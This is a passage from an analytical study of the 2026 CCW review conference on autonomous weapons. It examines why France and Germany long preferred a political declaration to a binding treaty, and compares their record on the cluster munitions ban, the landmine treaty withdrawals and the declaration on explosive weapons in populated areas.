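The most widely discussed plan for the review conference came from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair its committee on autonomous weapons. On 23 October he circulated a draft mandate to negotiate a protocol, with fifteen days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold notes that this gave negotiators a year more than the seven-country proposal did. Norway wanted a mandate for prohibitions and regulations, and Egypt wanted a fixed deadline. Belgium warned that failure to adopt a treaty mandate "would significantly weaken stakeholders' confidence" in the CCW.

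The United States favoured voluntary, non-binding norms, as JURIST reports, and proposed a five-year process. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, says that Bonnie Docherty, senior arms adviser at Human Rights Watch, dismissed that timetable and said states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Docherty had worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Those treaties suggest that negotiations can be quick, but the states that relied most on the weapons did not join either one.

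Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday 16 November. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while the American delegates were looking for a text everyone could accept. Once discussions began, a clear majority supported Schialer's two-year plan, and about a dozen states wanted a protocol within one year.

According to Løvold, by Thursday evening delegates had put every operative part of the plan in square brackets, which mark disputed text. They had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". In another heavily qualified sentence, the main purpose of the result became to "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

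On Friday afternoon a new draft suggested a "framework protocol". Hardly anyone seemed to know what this was, since the CCW is already a framework convention. Overnight, states that wanted a treaty made one concession after another to win over Russia and the United States:

- The "framework protocol" became an ordinary "protocol".
- The protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol".
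- The presumption disappeared, leaving an instrument with binding and non-binding "elements".
- At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The first change helped supporters of a treaty by replacing an obscure term with a familiar one. Losing the "presumption of a protocol" probably hurt them most. Under that presumption, a government that preferred a declaration would have had to argue against the expected outcome. Once it was removed, a treaty and a declaration were equally possible, and either side could wait for the other to give in. The 2:00 text still committed states to negotiating and to including prohibitions, but Russia would not accept those words. Its head of delegation reportedly said that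 Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind.

The conference gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus. The group is then to recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to JURIST. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

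Both reactions are understandable. The GGE's previous task was to formulate elements of an instrument, and it is now supposed to produce the instrument itself. But the parties are no closer to agreeing on its legal force than they were in 2023.

### Conflicting reports on France and Germany

A month before the conference, France and Germany seemed to side with the states that wanted a treaty. On 22 October they joined a coalition of 50 states in a statement calling for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which is also based on the Guardian's reporting. Ireland led the coalition, which included Italy, Brazil and Mexico. Britain did not support the statement.

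After the conference, however, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Guardian listed France and Germany with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that resisted being bound by a new law and advocated a non-binding agreement. The same article said that European and NATO states had expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol. Other reports said Britain, France and Germany favoured negotiations that left the legal status of the result open.

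The last of these accounts is the easiest to reconcile with the rest. A government that wanted to start negotiating soon, without promising to accept a treaty at the end, could sign the October statement and be willing to consider a protocol. A reporter could also reasonably describe that government as resisting a binding law. Its position would also fit the September 2025 statement, in which France and Germany said they were ready to negotiate "an instrument".

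Alternatively, France and Germany may have asked for a strict mandate in October and retreated in November, when it was clear that Russia and the United States would refuse. Or the Guardian may have grouped together governments with rather different views. France and Germany joined both the 2025 statement and the October one, but Britain joined neither, so the three started the conference from different positions even if they ended it with similar requests.

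Campaigners' totals do not establish whether France or Germany had asked for a treaty. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument. A government content with either a treaty or a declaration could meet that much looser description. A place on the list would therefore show only that France or Germany had not ruled out a treaty.

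If France and Germany did want to negotiate while leaving the legal status open, the text on the screen at 2:00 on Saturday was close to their preference. Russia then removed "negotiate", so they did not get what they wanted either. Their flexibility had plausibly already made it easier to drop the word "protocol" earlier in the night, because Russia and the United States would have found a binding text harder to resist if every large European state had insisted on one. But delegates bargained behind closed doors, so it is hard to tell who offered which concession.

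Neither government was obviously under public pressure to avoid a treaty. Løvold cites a survey in which 94 per cent of British respondents wanted a treaty to control AI weapons, and support in France and Germany was about as strong. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, published the survey with the polling company Dynata. People can easily agree to "control" a weapon without considering what their own army might have to give up, so the exact percentage probably doesn't mean much.

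### What moved between 2017 and 2026

The table compares the positions France and Germany took in the GGE's first two years with those they held by the end of 2026.

| Question | 2017–2018 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Should states start negotiating? | France thought it too early; Germany supported a declaration first | Yes, on the basis of the GGE's text |
| Should they prohibit any autonomous weapons? | A prohibition was premature | Yes, weapons outside human control and weapons that cannot comply with IHL |
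| Which weapons should the rules cover? | Fully autonomous weapons, "which do not exist to date" | Weapons with partial autonomy as well, including some in service |
| How much control should people keep? | "Sufficient human control" | Enough for the context, in the language of the rolling text |
| Should the result be legally binding? | France thought this neither realistic nor desirable; Germany supported a declaration | Reportedly open |
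| Where should states negotiate? | In the CCW | In the CCW |

The scope of the proposed rules changed most. In 2017 France and Germany proposed commitments on machines that no army had, and by 2022 they wanted to regulate existing weapons.

Their view of timing also changed clearly, as the 2025 statement shows. Their position on legal force changed less, and the evidence for that change is less certain. Moving from "neither realistic nor desirable" to an open question would be a real shift for France, but France could still reject a treaty in 2028. Germany's governing parties had promised since 2018 to get the weapons banned worldwide, but in Geneva, Germany did not join Austria, Belgium and Ireland in proposing the protocol that could have banned them.

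Their choice of forum hardly changed. The 2025 statement committed its signatories to negotiations "within the CCW", where Russia and the United States can block agreement. Some supporters of a treaty now want to negotiate elsewhere. Løvold reports that Grete Herlofson, Secretary-General of the Norwegian Red Cross, said before the conference that she would be "very surprised" if the two countries accepted any legal restrictions there. She urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process like those that produced the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. France and Germany signed nothing in 2025 that commits them to joining such a process.

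## Why did they prefer a declaration to a treaty?

France and Germany may have proposed a declaration because they disliked binding limits, or because they thought a treaty was out of reach. A government that disliked binding limits would refuse a treaty even if every other state were ready to sign, whereas one that only doubted the others' willingness would probably join if they did. The evidence suggests five possible motives: seeking a compromise between opposing states under the consensus rule, keeping military options open, a belief that existing law was enough, loyalty to allies, and, in Germany's case, domestic politics combined with the wish to agree with Paris. These overlap, and some fit one government much better than the other.

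### When states choose soft law

*Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) summarises Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's 2000 theory of when states prefer non-binding commitments, which scholars call "soft law". An agreement can be hard or soft in three respects: whether it creates a legal obligation, how precise its rules are, and whether it gives a third party, such as a court, the power to interpret and enforce them. Weakness in any of these makes it softer. A CCW protocol on autonomous weapons would be legally binding, but it would probably have no court or inspectors, and a duty to keep "context appropriate" control is not very precise. The protocol and the declaration therefore differed less than the argument between their supporters suggests.

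According to Abbott and Snidal, states tend to choose hard law when they have a lot to gain from cooperation and a lot to lose if others cheat. They tend to choose soft law when a binding agreement would be hard to reach, because there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, ratification is difficult, the subject is politically charged, or the burdens fall unevenly. Soft law also intrudes less on sovereignty and lets governments learn more before they commit themselves.

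Almost all of this applied to autonomous weapons in 2017. Over a hundred states had to agree about a technology they could not define, and a ban would have burdened mainly the few that could build the weapons. On this theory, even governments that had no objection to treaties might well have started with a declaration.

The risk of cheating is a reason to prefer a treaty, but a weaker one than it looks. Dahlmann and Dickow note that a software update could fairly easily make an existing weapon more autonomous, and that any attempt to verify compliance would face this problem. A government worried about its rivals' updates might want binding rules, but a treaty without inspections wouldn't catch those updates either.

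Abbott and Snidal describe three ways weak commitments grow into strong ones. States can adopt a general framework treaty and add precise rules later, as the CCW's parties do with protocols. A few states can make a treaty that others join over time, which is what supporters of the landmine ban hoped for. Or states can start with a non-binding text and turn it into law. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, published a report on autonomous weapons that followed this last route. It proposed an eventual binding convention and, in the meantime, at least a non-binding code of conduct to guide the negotiators.

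Shaffer and Pollack think this account is too optimistic. They argue that soft law tends to build towards hard law when powerful states agree, but that when they disagree, some promote soft texts to weaken rules they dislike. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food. There was no treaty on autonomous weapons to weaken, but states could have used a declaration to prevent one, as Frank Sauer feared. He had good reason to worry, because the military powers and the supporters of a ban were so far apart.

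### A text the major powers might accept

According to Rubner's *Diplomats vs. Robots* (2020), German diplomats presented themselves as mediators between supporters and opponents of an enforceable ban, and pushed for soft law that every state could accept. Rubner defends the policy, arguing that states accept non-binding commitments more readily because they can deviate later if circumstances change, and that a ban matters little unless the countries able to build the weapons join it. Rubner adds that states have broken binding arms treaties and that soft law has sometimes worked, so legal form alone doesn't determine how well governments comply.

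Dahlmann and Dickow say that Heiko Maas, then Germany's foreign minister, also described the declaration as one step towards a binding ban. They expected the consensus rule to produce such a compromise.

France gave a similar account of its own role. In a working paper for the CCW's annual meeting, France (2024) called the convention the only forum that could produce measures all states would accept and the likely developers of LAWS would therefore carry out. The government wrote in *Resolution 78/241 « Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems »* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General, that its proposals had aimed from the start "to build bridges between the differing views".

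A government that simply disliked treaties could say all of this too. But later in the same submission, France "supports the negotiation and adoption of an Additional Protocol to the CCW". The GGE's mandate left the legal form open, so France did not have to endorse a binding text, and a government opposed to binding limits in principle would have been unlikely to do so. Elsewhere France wrote only that an instrument "could" take the form of a protocol, and some reports from November 2026 described France as content to leave the question open. France seems to have been willing to accept a protocol without insisting on one.

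The bridging explanation would be hard to sustain if Russia and the United States accepted a binding protocol and France or Germany still held out for a declaration. Neither Russia nor the United States has accepted one, so the explanation has not been tested this way. France's position in 2018 is weaker evidence against it, because France called a binding instrument undesirable as well as unrealistic. A mediator might well call a treaty unrealistic, but calling it undesirable means taking a side. Bridging therefore fits Germany's conduct in Geneva fairly well throughout, and France's much better in 2024 than in 2018.

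### The weapons France wanted to keep

France has military reasons to care about what a treaty covers, because it renounces fully autonomous weapons but wants partially autonomous ones. The armed forces ministry's Defence Ethics Committee explained the difference in April 2021, in an opinion the minister had requested.

The committee uses "fully autonomous" for a weapon that can change its own operating rules, and so may act outside the framework its commanders set. With a partially autonomous weapon, which cannot change its rules, the commander assesses the situation and then assigns it particular tasks within limits of time and space. These tasks can include identifying and attacking targets. The committee thought that even a fully autonomous weapon would still depend on its makers, because people write the software, including any rule that lets the system disregard the other rules.

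Suppose a commander sends ten drones to destroy tanks in a particular valley between 4:00 and 6:00. The drones find the tanks, divide them up and attack without asking anyone. They are still only partially autonomous under the committee's guidelines. If the tanks drive out of the valley, the drones have to let them go until someone in the chain of command approves a new mission. One drone may not send another after them on its own initiative, and only the chain of command may change the targets or call off the attack. Drones that could decide for themselves to chase the tanks, or to attack a supply convoy instead, would be fully autonomous, and France would not use them.

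Many other governments would call both sets of drones LAWS.

The committee rejected fully autonomous weapons because they would break the chain of command, could not be guaranteed to comply with IHL and would contradict the ethics of the military profession. They would also conflict with a French constitutional principle that leaves the authorities free to decide how to use the armed forces, which they could not do if a weapon chose its own mission. The committee wanted France to refuse to make, export or use the weapons. According to ActuIA, a French publication on AI, the ministry responded by condemning any wish to develop, use or export them.

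Such weapons were also a distant prospect. AI for Humanity, the French initiative behind the report *For a Meaningful AI*, noted that many experts thought machines with a human-like ability to adapt to any situation were a long way off.

The committee took a different view of partial autonomy, which it expected to speed up operations, help weapons penetrate strong defences, make strikes more precise and keep soldiers out of danger. It also saw risks, including faster escalation, hacking, and a temptation to use force too often because one's own soldiers are safe. On balance, it wanted France to have partially autonomous weapons under strict conditions, and to continue research so that French forces could defend themselves against enemies with fewer scruples.

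A treaty with a broad definition could therefore have cost France something, which gave it a good reason to avoid negotiations in 2017.

Germany's military interest is less clear. Lieutenant General Ludwig Leinhos, then head of the German cyber command, told the Munich Security Conference in early 2018 that Germany had "no intention of procuring" autonomous systems, though it would prepare to defend itself against them. Futurism's *No Killer Robots, Please* reported this as a refusal to develop the weapons. Dahlmann and Dickow found that German soldiers tended to dislike the loss of control and doubted that combat robots would help them much. Yet the armed forces were already planning for more weapons with partial autonomy, and Germany, like most CCW members, opposed any definition that would extend a ban to systems already in service.

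Leinhos's statement was therefore compatible with buying quite capable machines, especially if he meant self-aware weapons, as in Germany's official definition. It is also weak evidence of what Germany will buy now, after years of drone warfare in Ukraine.

ECFR reported in 2018 that some governments also feared a ban would restrict their research on other kinds of AI. Germany was still writing its national AI strategy and may not have wanted to limit its options so early. The EU likewise told the Geneva meetings that their work "should not hamper progress in civilian research and development".

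If France agreed to treaty rules that really constrained its partially autonomous weapons, that would count against the military explanation. France went some way towards this in 2024, when it attached to its submission a list of treaty elements drawn up with Germany and five other European countries. Under these, states would take measures to limit the types of target such weapons can attack and the duration, area and scale of their use. But each state would design its own measures, and France told the CCW later that year that the weapons should be subject to "national measures" rather than a ban.

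France could sign a treaty like that without giving up much militarily, because the treaty would firmly prohibit weapons France had already renounced and let France decide how tightly to regulate the ones it wanted. Military interests can explain why France avoided a treaty of unknown scope in 2017 and supported a protocol in 2024, when the two-tier approach had become the likely model. They explain the content France wanted better than they explain its choice of legal form.

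### Was existing law enough?

A government that thinks IHL already covers autonomous weapons doesn't need a treaty, though it may find a declaration useful as a reminder. Some of France and Germany's proposals fit this view, since IHL already forbids most of the weapons on their 2024 list of prohibitions. France based even the ban on weapons completely outside human control largely on existing law, arguing that there could be no lasting assurance that such weapons would comply with it.

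States disagree about whether IHL requires human control. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, report that Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC consider control and judgment an implicit requirement of IHL, while the United States treats them as useful guidance on how to comply. If the American reading is right, supporters of human control have a stronger reason to want a treaty, because control would otherwise remain optional. France, Germany and nine other European states take a more flexible position in a 2025 working paper that the chapter cites. They hold that the human involvement the law requires depends on the context.

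France and Germany called for new rules in the 42-state statement of September 2025, which counts against this explanation. Bruun and colleagues report that the states that thought existing law sufficient wanted only more technical discussion. So if France and Germany ever thought the law only needed restating, they had apparently changed their minds by then.

Armed forces have their own reasons to want clearer law, since a general who is unsure whether a weapon is lawful may not use it. EGE's *Cadre juridique éthique et normatif*, a French study of battlefield robots, starts from the premise that a robotic weapon has military value only if France can use it without risking prosecution at the International Criminal Court or a political crisis at home.

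### Allies in Washington, partners in Paris

Solidarity with the United States is the weakest of the five explanations. French and German forces expect to fight alongside American ones, and the Defence Ethics Committee listed interoperability in coalitions among the benefits of partial autonomy. But the United States rejected the Franco-German declaration in 2017, so the proposal itself departed from American policy. In 2025 both governments broke with Washington over negotiations by signing the statement of the 42, which is clear evidence against this motive. They also had no common allied position to follow, since NATO's members were divided over the same statement.

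Germany's relationship with France better explains its support for a declaration. ECFR noted that Germany generally wanted a joint position with France, especially after Donald Trump became US president. Dahlmann and Dickow wrote in 2019 that the declaration was only a first step for Germany, whereas France had not shown openness to binding instruments. The joint 2017 proposal could contain only what both governments accepted, so it may be better evidence of France's limits than of Germany's.

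The German government faced domestic pressure for a ban. In 2013, four years before the joint paper, the governing parties had promised to work for a ban on "fully automated" weapons that take people out of the decision to use force. The public was uneasy about military matters in general. The Greens and the Left went further than the government and demanded a binding ban, outside the CCW if necessary. Rubner records that the Bundestag dismissed three of their initiatives in 2020. In January 2019 it had rejected a Green proposal that Germany press for autonomous weapons to be put back on the list of technologies excluded from the European Defence Fund.

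The Greens then had a chance to act on their view, holding the foreign ministry from December 2021 to May 2025. During those years Germany kept writing joint papers with France for the CCW and did not move towards a treaty outside it. Germany declared itself ready to negotiate in September 2025, under a government led by the conservative CDU. The Greens had coalition partners to consider, so this is not a clean test of whether party politics was decisive, but changes of government in Berlin account for little of the timing.

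The explanation that Germany wanted a joint position with France fits the evidence better. In Geneva, Germany does not appear to have supported any binding instrument that France opposed, even when its own coalition agreement called for a worldwide ban. But the two foreign ministries may simply have agreed. Neither possibility explains what France wanted.

### Other non-binding texts on military AI

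France and Germany have supported several other non-binding texts since 2017, which might suggest a habit. One is the American-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which commits governments to obey IHL and to use military AI within a responsible human chain of command. By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed it (Vergun, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*).

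The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced three more texts: a call to action in The Hague in 2023, a blueprint in Seoul in 2024 and "pathways to action" in 2026. The 2026 text invites governments and companies to test systems thoroughly, review their legality, keep records that investigators can follow and train the people who use them. Much of the wording is loose, with governments asked to "consider" risk assessments, and to share information and visit one another's facilities where national security allows. The text mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence only as advances that might outpace the methods for checking that a system is safe. It has no list of endorsing states, so it is weaker evidence about France and Germany than a text they signed.

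France also hosted the AI Action Summit of February 2025, which produced the Paris declaration on maintaining human control in AI-enabled weapon systems. Later that month, the European Union (2025) told the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe that 27 countries had endorsed the declaration. Those countries recalled their duties under international humanitarian law and promoted principles for the responsible use of military AI.

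France and Germany were working on a treaty during the same period in which they signed these texts, so their signatures are not good evidence of aversion to binding limits. In December 2023, ten months after the United States launched its declaration, both governments voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. They submitted their elements of an instrument to the GGE in March 2024, and seven months after the Paris declaration they said they were ready to negotiate. The non-binding texts also apply to software that sorts intelligence or plans supplies, and a government can reasonably want a treaty on weapons and only guidelines for the rest.

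The texts confirm that France and Germany find soft law convenient. They also show that signing a non-binding text did not stop either government from moving towards negotiations.

### How much the 2017 proposal can prove

A simple calculation, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates, shows how far each piece of evidence should shift a judgment between two hypotheses. Hypothesis A is that a government would avoid binding limits whatever other states did. Hypothesis B is that it would accept binding limits, but proposes whatever seems most likely to get the other states to agree. The calculation starts by treating the two as equally likely.

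A government averse to binding limits would almost certainly have preferred a declaration in 2017, so give that a probability of 0.9. A bridge-builder might have tried something else, such as a weak treaty, so give it 0.6. Multiply each starting probability by the chance of the proposal under that hypothesis, then work out A's share of the total:

- Aversion: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- Bridging: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30
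- Probability of aversion: 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60

Governments averse to binding limits and bridge-builders would both probably have proposed a declaration, so the proposal is weak evidence of aversion. Out of a hundred governments, half of each kind, 45 averse ones and 30 bridge-builders would have proposed one. The proposal therefore raises the probability of aversion only from 50% to 60% (45 of 75).

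In 2025 France and Germany said they were ready to negotiate. Suppose an averse government would do this with a probability of 0.4, perhaps because it expected Russia to block the talks anyway, and a bridge-builder with a probability of 0.8. The calculation now starts from 60% and 40%:

- Aversion: 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.24
- Bridging: 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32
- Probability of aversion: 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.32) = 0.43, to two decimal places

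Aversion is now slightly less likely than it was at the start. The 2017 proposal was one and a half times as likely under aversion as under the other hypothesis, but the 2025 statement is twice as likely under the other hypothesis as under aversion.

The result depends heavily on how one reads the word "instrument". An averse government could sign the statement fairly easily if it expected the instrument to be a declaration. If that raises its probability of signing from 0.4 to 0.6, the probability of aversion is 53% instead of 43%. Either signing probability is reasonable, so the 2025 statement doesn't settle the question.

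Treating France and Germany as one government also hides how their records on a treaty differ. France's remark in 2018 that a treaty was undesirable is stronger evidence of aversion to one than the joint proposal, because a government trying to broker a compromise would have been unlikely to say that. France's support for a protocol in 2024 is strong evidence in the other direction. Germany's record contains no comparable remark against a treaty, and its governments had been promising a ban since 2013.

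The strongest evidence would be a choice that the two hypotheses predict differently. Governments may face such a choice when the GGE makes its recommendation at the end of its new mandate. If Russia and the United States dropped their objections to a protocol and France still asked for a framework, bridging could hardly explain France's position. A French or German refusal to join a treaty process outside the CCW would be much weaker evidence, because a government that wanted Russia and the United States to take part might also refuse.

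## Which arms limits have EU states accepted, refused or left?

France and Germany argued for more than a year that talks on cluster munitions belonged in the CCW. But in 2008 they signed a ban that other governments had made outside it, and that neither Russia nor the United States would accept. They have refused other limits, and five of their EU partners have recently left an arms treaty.

### Six limits on weapons

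The table covers five treaties and one political declaration.

| Limit | France | Germany | Rest of the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, CCW protocol (1995) | Joined | Joined | All joined |
| Anti-personnel landmines, treaty (1997) | Joined | Joined | All eventually joined; five have left |
| Cluster munitions, treaty (2008) | Joined after seeking exemptions | Joined after seeking exemptions | 17 of the other 25 members signed in 2008; Lithuania left in 2025 |
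| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | Joined | Joined | All joined |
| Nuclear weapons ban (2017) | Refused | Refused | Only Austria, Ireland and Malta joined |
| Explosive weapons in populated areas, declaration (2022) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Most endorsed |

Members of the laser protocol gave up almost nothing by joining, because no army relied on the weapons. The United States, Russia and China also joined. The protocol is therefore the least informative case about what European governments will give up.

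The Arms Trade Treaty sets rules for weapons exports. For example, a government may not approve a sale if it knows the buyer would use the weapons for genocide. EU members had already bound themselves to export criteria in their 2008 Common Position, so the treaty mainly meant new rules for other countries, and EU members have strongly supported it. The European Union's *Arms Trade Treaty* (2026), a statement to that year's conference of the parties, describes an EU project that has promoted the treaty since 2013 and now works with more than twenty partner states.

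The nuclear ban is the clearest case of refusal. France has its own nuclear arsenal, and Germany hosts American nuclear bombs as part of NATO's deterrent, so joining would have required both to change the basis of their defence. Neither took part in the negotiations. The three EU members that joined are all outside NATO.

### How France and Germany came to join the cluster munitions ban

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in flight and scatters smaller explosives (submunitions) over a wide area. Some fail to explode on landing and can kill people years later. In November 2006, a few months after Israel and Hezbollah used the weapons, six states including Austria, Ireland and Sweden asked the CCW's review conference to negotiate a binding instrument. In its joint position, the EU asked only for a group of experts to make recommendations. Neither proposal succeeded, so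 Norway started separate talks, the Oslo process. *The Role of the European Union* (Vlaskamp, 2010) traces how EU members behaved in both sets of talks.

Germany was more willing than France to accept binding rules. According to Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action's *Banning Cluster Munitions* (2009), Germany supported the mandate that the six states wanted. When that failed, it joined 24 other countries in calling for an agreement to ban unreliable or inaccurate cluster munitions. Lithuania also signed, but France did not. Similarly, France objected to a treaty on autonomous weapons more openly than Germany did.

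France and Germany attended the first Oslo conference on cluster munitions in February 2007, and both said that the CCW was the right place for the work. France argued that only the CCW could bring in the countries that used, made and exported the weapons. This concern was reasonable, since an EU official told Vlaskamp that the absent countries held an estimated 85 per cent of the world's stockpile. Germany made the same argument but suggested that if the CCW could not agree on a negotiating mandate by November, perhaps "the Oslo Process might take the lead".

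They nevertheless endorsed the conference's goal of a binding treaty by the end of 2008. In a paper for the CCW's experts, France (2007) described the two processes as complementary. An openDemocracy article accused France, Germany and others of trying "to have it both ways".

France and Germany tried to narrow the ban on cluster munitions. France wanted to exempt munitions with only a few submunitions or a self-destruct mechanism, and to allow ten years for phasing out some of the others. Germany proposed to ban unreliable and inaccurate types first, then phase out the rest and replace them with "alternative munitions", whose sensors look for individual targets. Both wanted the treaty to take effect only after 60 countries had ratified it. They also wanted their troops to be able to fight alongside allies that still used cluster munitions, above all the United States. The journal Disarmament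 Diplomacy places them in a loose group of "like-minded" countries, most of them American allies. In February 2008, France complained on the group's behalf that the organisers had not given its views a fair hearing.

The final negotiations took place in Dublin that May. On 23 May, a week before they ended, France announced that it was withdrawing its M26 rockets, more than 90 per cent of its stock, "even before knowing the treaty's definitive text". It also stopped asking for broad exemptions and a transition period, which seems to have influenced others in the like-minded group. Germany gave up on a transition period when many countries spoke against it. Its foreign and defence ministries endorsed the text on 29 May, and France and Germany both signed in December.

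By then they had secured most of what they needed. Germany had told the conference that it could not sign unless the treaty allowed sensor-guided submunitions. The negotiators agreed to exempt a weapon if it has fewer than ten submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and can electronically destroy and deactivate itself. France's BONUS and Germany's SMArt-155, artillery shells with two submunitions each, meet these conditions. France also did more than any other country to exclude submunitions heavier than twenty kilograms from the ban, which kept a French weapon for breaking up runways legal. Members got eight years to destroy their stocks instead of six. Article 21, the part of the treaty campaigners disliked most, lets members take part in operations with countries that have not joined.

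The submunitions in BONUS and SMArt-155 scan the ground and fire at a vehicle that nobody has individually selected, so they would arguably count as LAWS under the GGE's 2026 characterization. In 2008, Germany presented sensors like these as both safer for civilians and more efficient. France and Germany joined the cluster munitions ban after making sure they could keep weapons that a treaty on LAWS might now regulate.

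Still, France and Germany gave up large stockpiles of cluster munitions. France had 22,000 rockets and 13,000 shells, containing about 15 million submunitions, and Germany had at least 33 million submunitions. But the weapons' military value was doubtful by then. France had not used cluster munitions since 1991, and Germany said it had never used them. Campaigners argued that unexploded submunitions slowed friendly troops and turned local people against those troops. In April 2008 the charity Handicap International presented a petition with more than 525,000 signatures at France's National Assembly.

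Vlaskamp later surveyed 45 people, including officials and campaigners, from 22 EU countries. Of the 44 who answered a question about the campaigners' role, 43 considered it important or very important. Of the 22 civil servants from countries that had signed the treaty, 17 thought the weapons mattered little or not at all to their national security. But only one respondent was French, and the survey took place after governments had decided, when officials had some reason to play down what their country had given up.

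France and Germany probably joined the cluster munitions treaty because its final text spared the weapons and the alliance they cared about, and because their old stocks had become an embarrassment. They kept working on a CCW protocol for countries outside the treaty, although Germany insisted that the protocol must not legalise cluster munitions. In 2007 they had defended their preference for the CCW with almost the same argument that France used about LAWS in 2024, yet they still joined a treaty made elsewhere. The argument is therefore a poor guide to whether they would join a LAWS treaty made outside the CCW, and they might well join one if they could shape it first.

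### Explosive weapons in towns

France and Germany wanted only a declaration on the use of bombs, shells and rockets in towns, and Ireland led consultations on one from 2019. In November 2019, France, Germany and Britain submitted a joint paper, *EWIPA* ("explosive weapons in populated areas"), in which they said existing international humanitarian law was already "a sufficient framework" for protecting civilians in cities.

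The three governments proposed practical measures instead of new law. Armies should have a clear chain of command, strict targeting procedures and better legal training, and they should review their tactics and share good practice. The governments did not want the declaration to state or imply that every use of explosive weapons in a town was unlawful, since this depended on the circumstances. They wanted it to condemn the use of improvised bombs and human shields, and to recognise that failing to use legitimate force could have serious humanitarian consequences.

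Much of this resembles the 2017 Franco-German proposal on LAWS, which also restated the law and left practical measures to each state. But some supporters of that proposal had expected further steps, and a rival group wanted to negotiate a treaty. The consultations on explosive weapons, by contrast, aimed at a declaration from the start.

States endorsed the resulting declaration in Dublin in November 2022. It commits armed forces to restrict or refrain from using explosive weapons in populated areas, "as appropriate", when they expect civilian harm. This goes somewhat further than the joint paper, which proposed no restriction on the weapons themselves, but it leaves a lot to the commander's judgment. Germany was among the first to endorse the declaration and has since encouraged other states to join follow-up work, according to the country profile *Germany*.

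Artillery and air-dropped bombs are basic equipment for the French and German armies, and a binding rule against using them in towns would apply where much modern fighting happens. Nobody offered France and Germany a treaty, so the case can't prove that they would have refused one. But a government that calls existing law sufficient is unlikely to want new law. By 2025, France and Germany no longer considered existing law sufficient for autonomous weapons.

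In the same joint paper, they also asked that the declaration urge all states to ratify the CCW and its five protocols, the landmine treaty and the cluster munitions treaty. They were willing to promote binding rules on weapons they had already given up, but opposed any suggestion that explosive weapons needed new ones.

### Russia's neighbours leave two treaties

Members of the 1997 landmine treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks. The United States, Russia and China never joined, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Within the EU, only Finland and Greece still opposed the treaty at the end of the negotiations.

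The EU members that border Russia joined the mine ban later. Delval and Rogers (2025), in *Legality and Reality*, date Lithuania's ratification to 2003, Estonia's accession to 2004 and Latvia's to 2005. Finland and Poland followed in 2012. Finland had held out because it wanted mines to defend its 1,300-kilometre border. It chose cluster munitions to replace the mines, which is partly why it refused the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Its army estimated that replacing the cluster munitions too would cost more than a billion euros.

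Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland have all left the landmine treaty. The defence ministers of the first four jointly recommended withdrawal on 18 March 2025, according to the American Society of International Law. Finland's prime minister followed in April. The three Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, describes this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

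The departing governments all cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In StratPost's *Finland Exits Ottawa Anti-Landmines Treaty*, the Finnish ministry attributes the withdrawal to the country's defence needs and Europe's worsening security. Russia is not bound by the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine.

The treaty's withdrawal rules gave them another reason to act quickly. A member must give six months' notice and, as under the CCW, stays bound if it is at war when the notice runs out. A government that wants to be able to use mines against a feared attack therefore has to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine, which was already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, but the other members replied that the treaty did not allow this.

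Finland, now free to acquire landmines, plans to buy one million for €100 million, with contracts by late 2027 and production from 2028, as Zaghloul (2026) reports in *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*. Newdick (2026), in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, connects the plan to Russia's military build-up near NATO's northern members. Lithuania also planned to make mines with Finland, according to Brussels Signal (2025).

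Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argues that the withdrawals needlessly put civilians at risk. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people worldwide in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The demining charity MAG also regretted the withdrawals but acknowledged that Russia's neighbours had legitimate fears.

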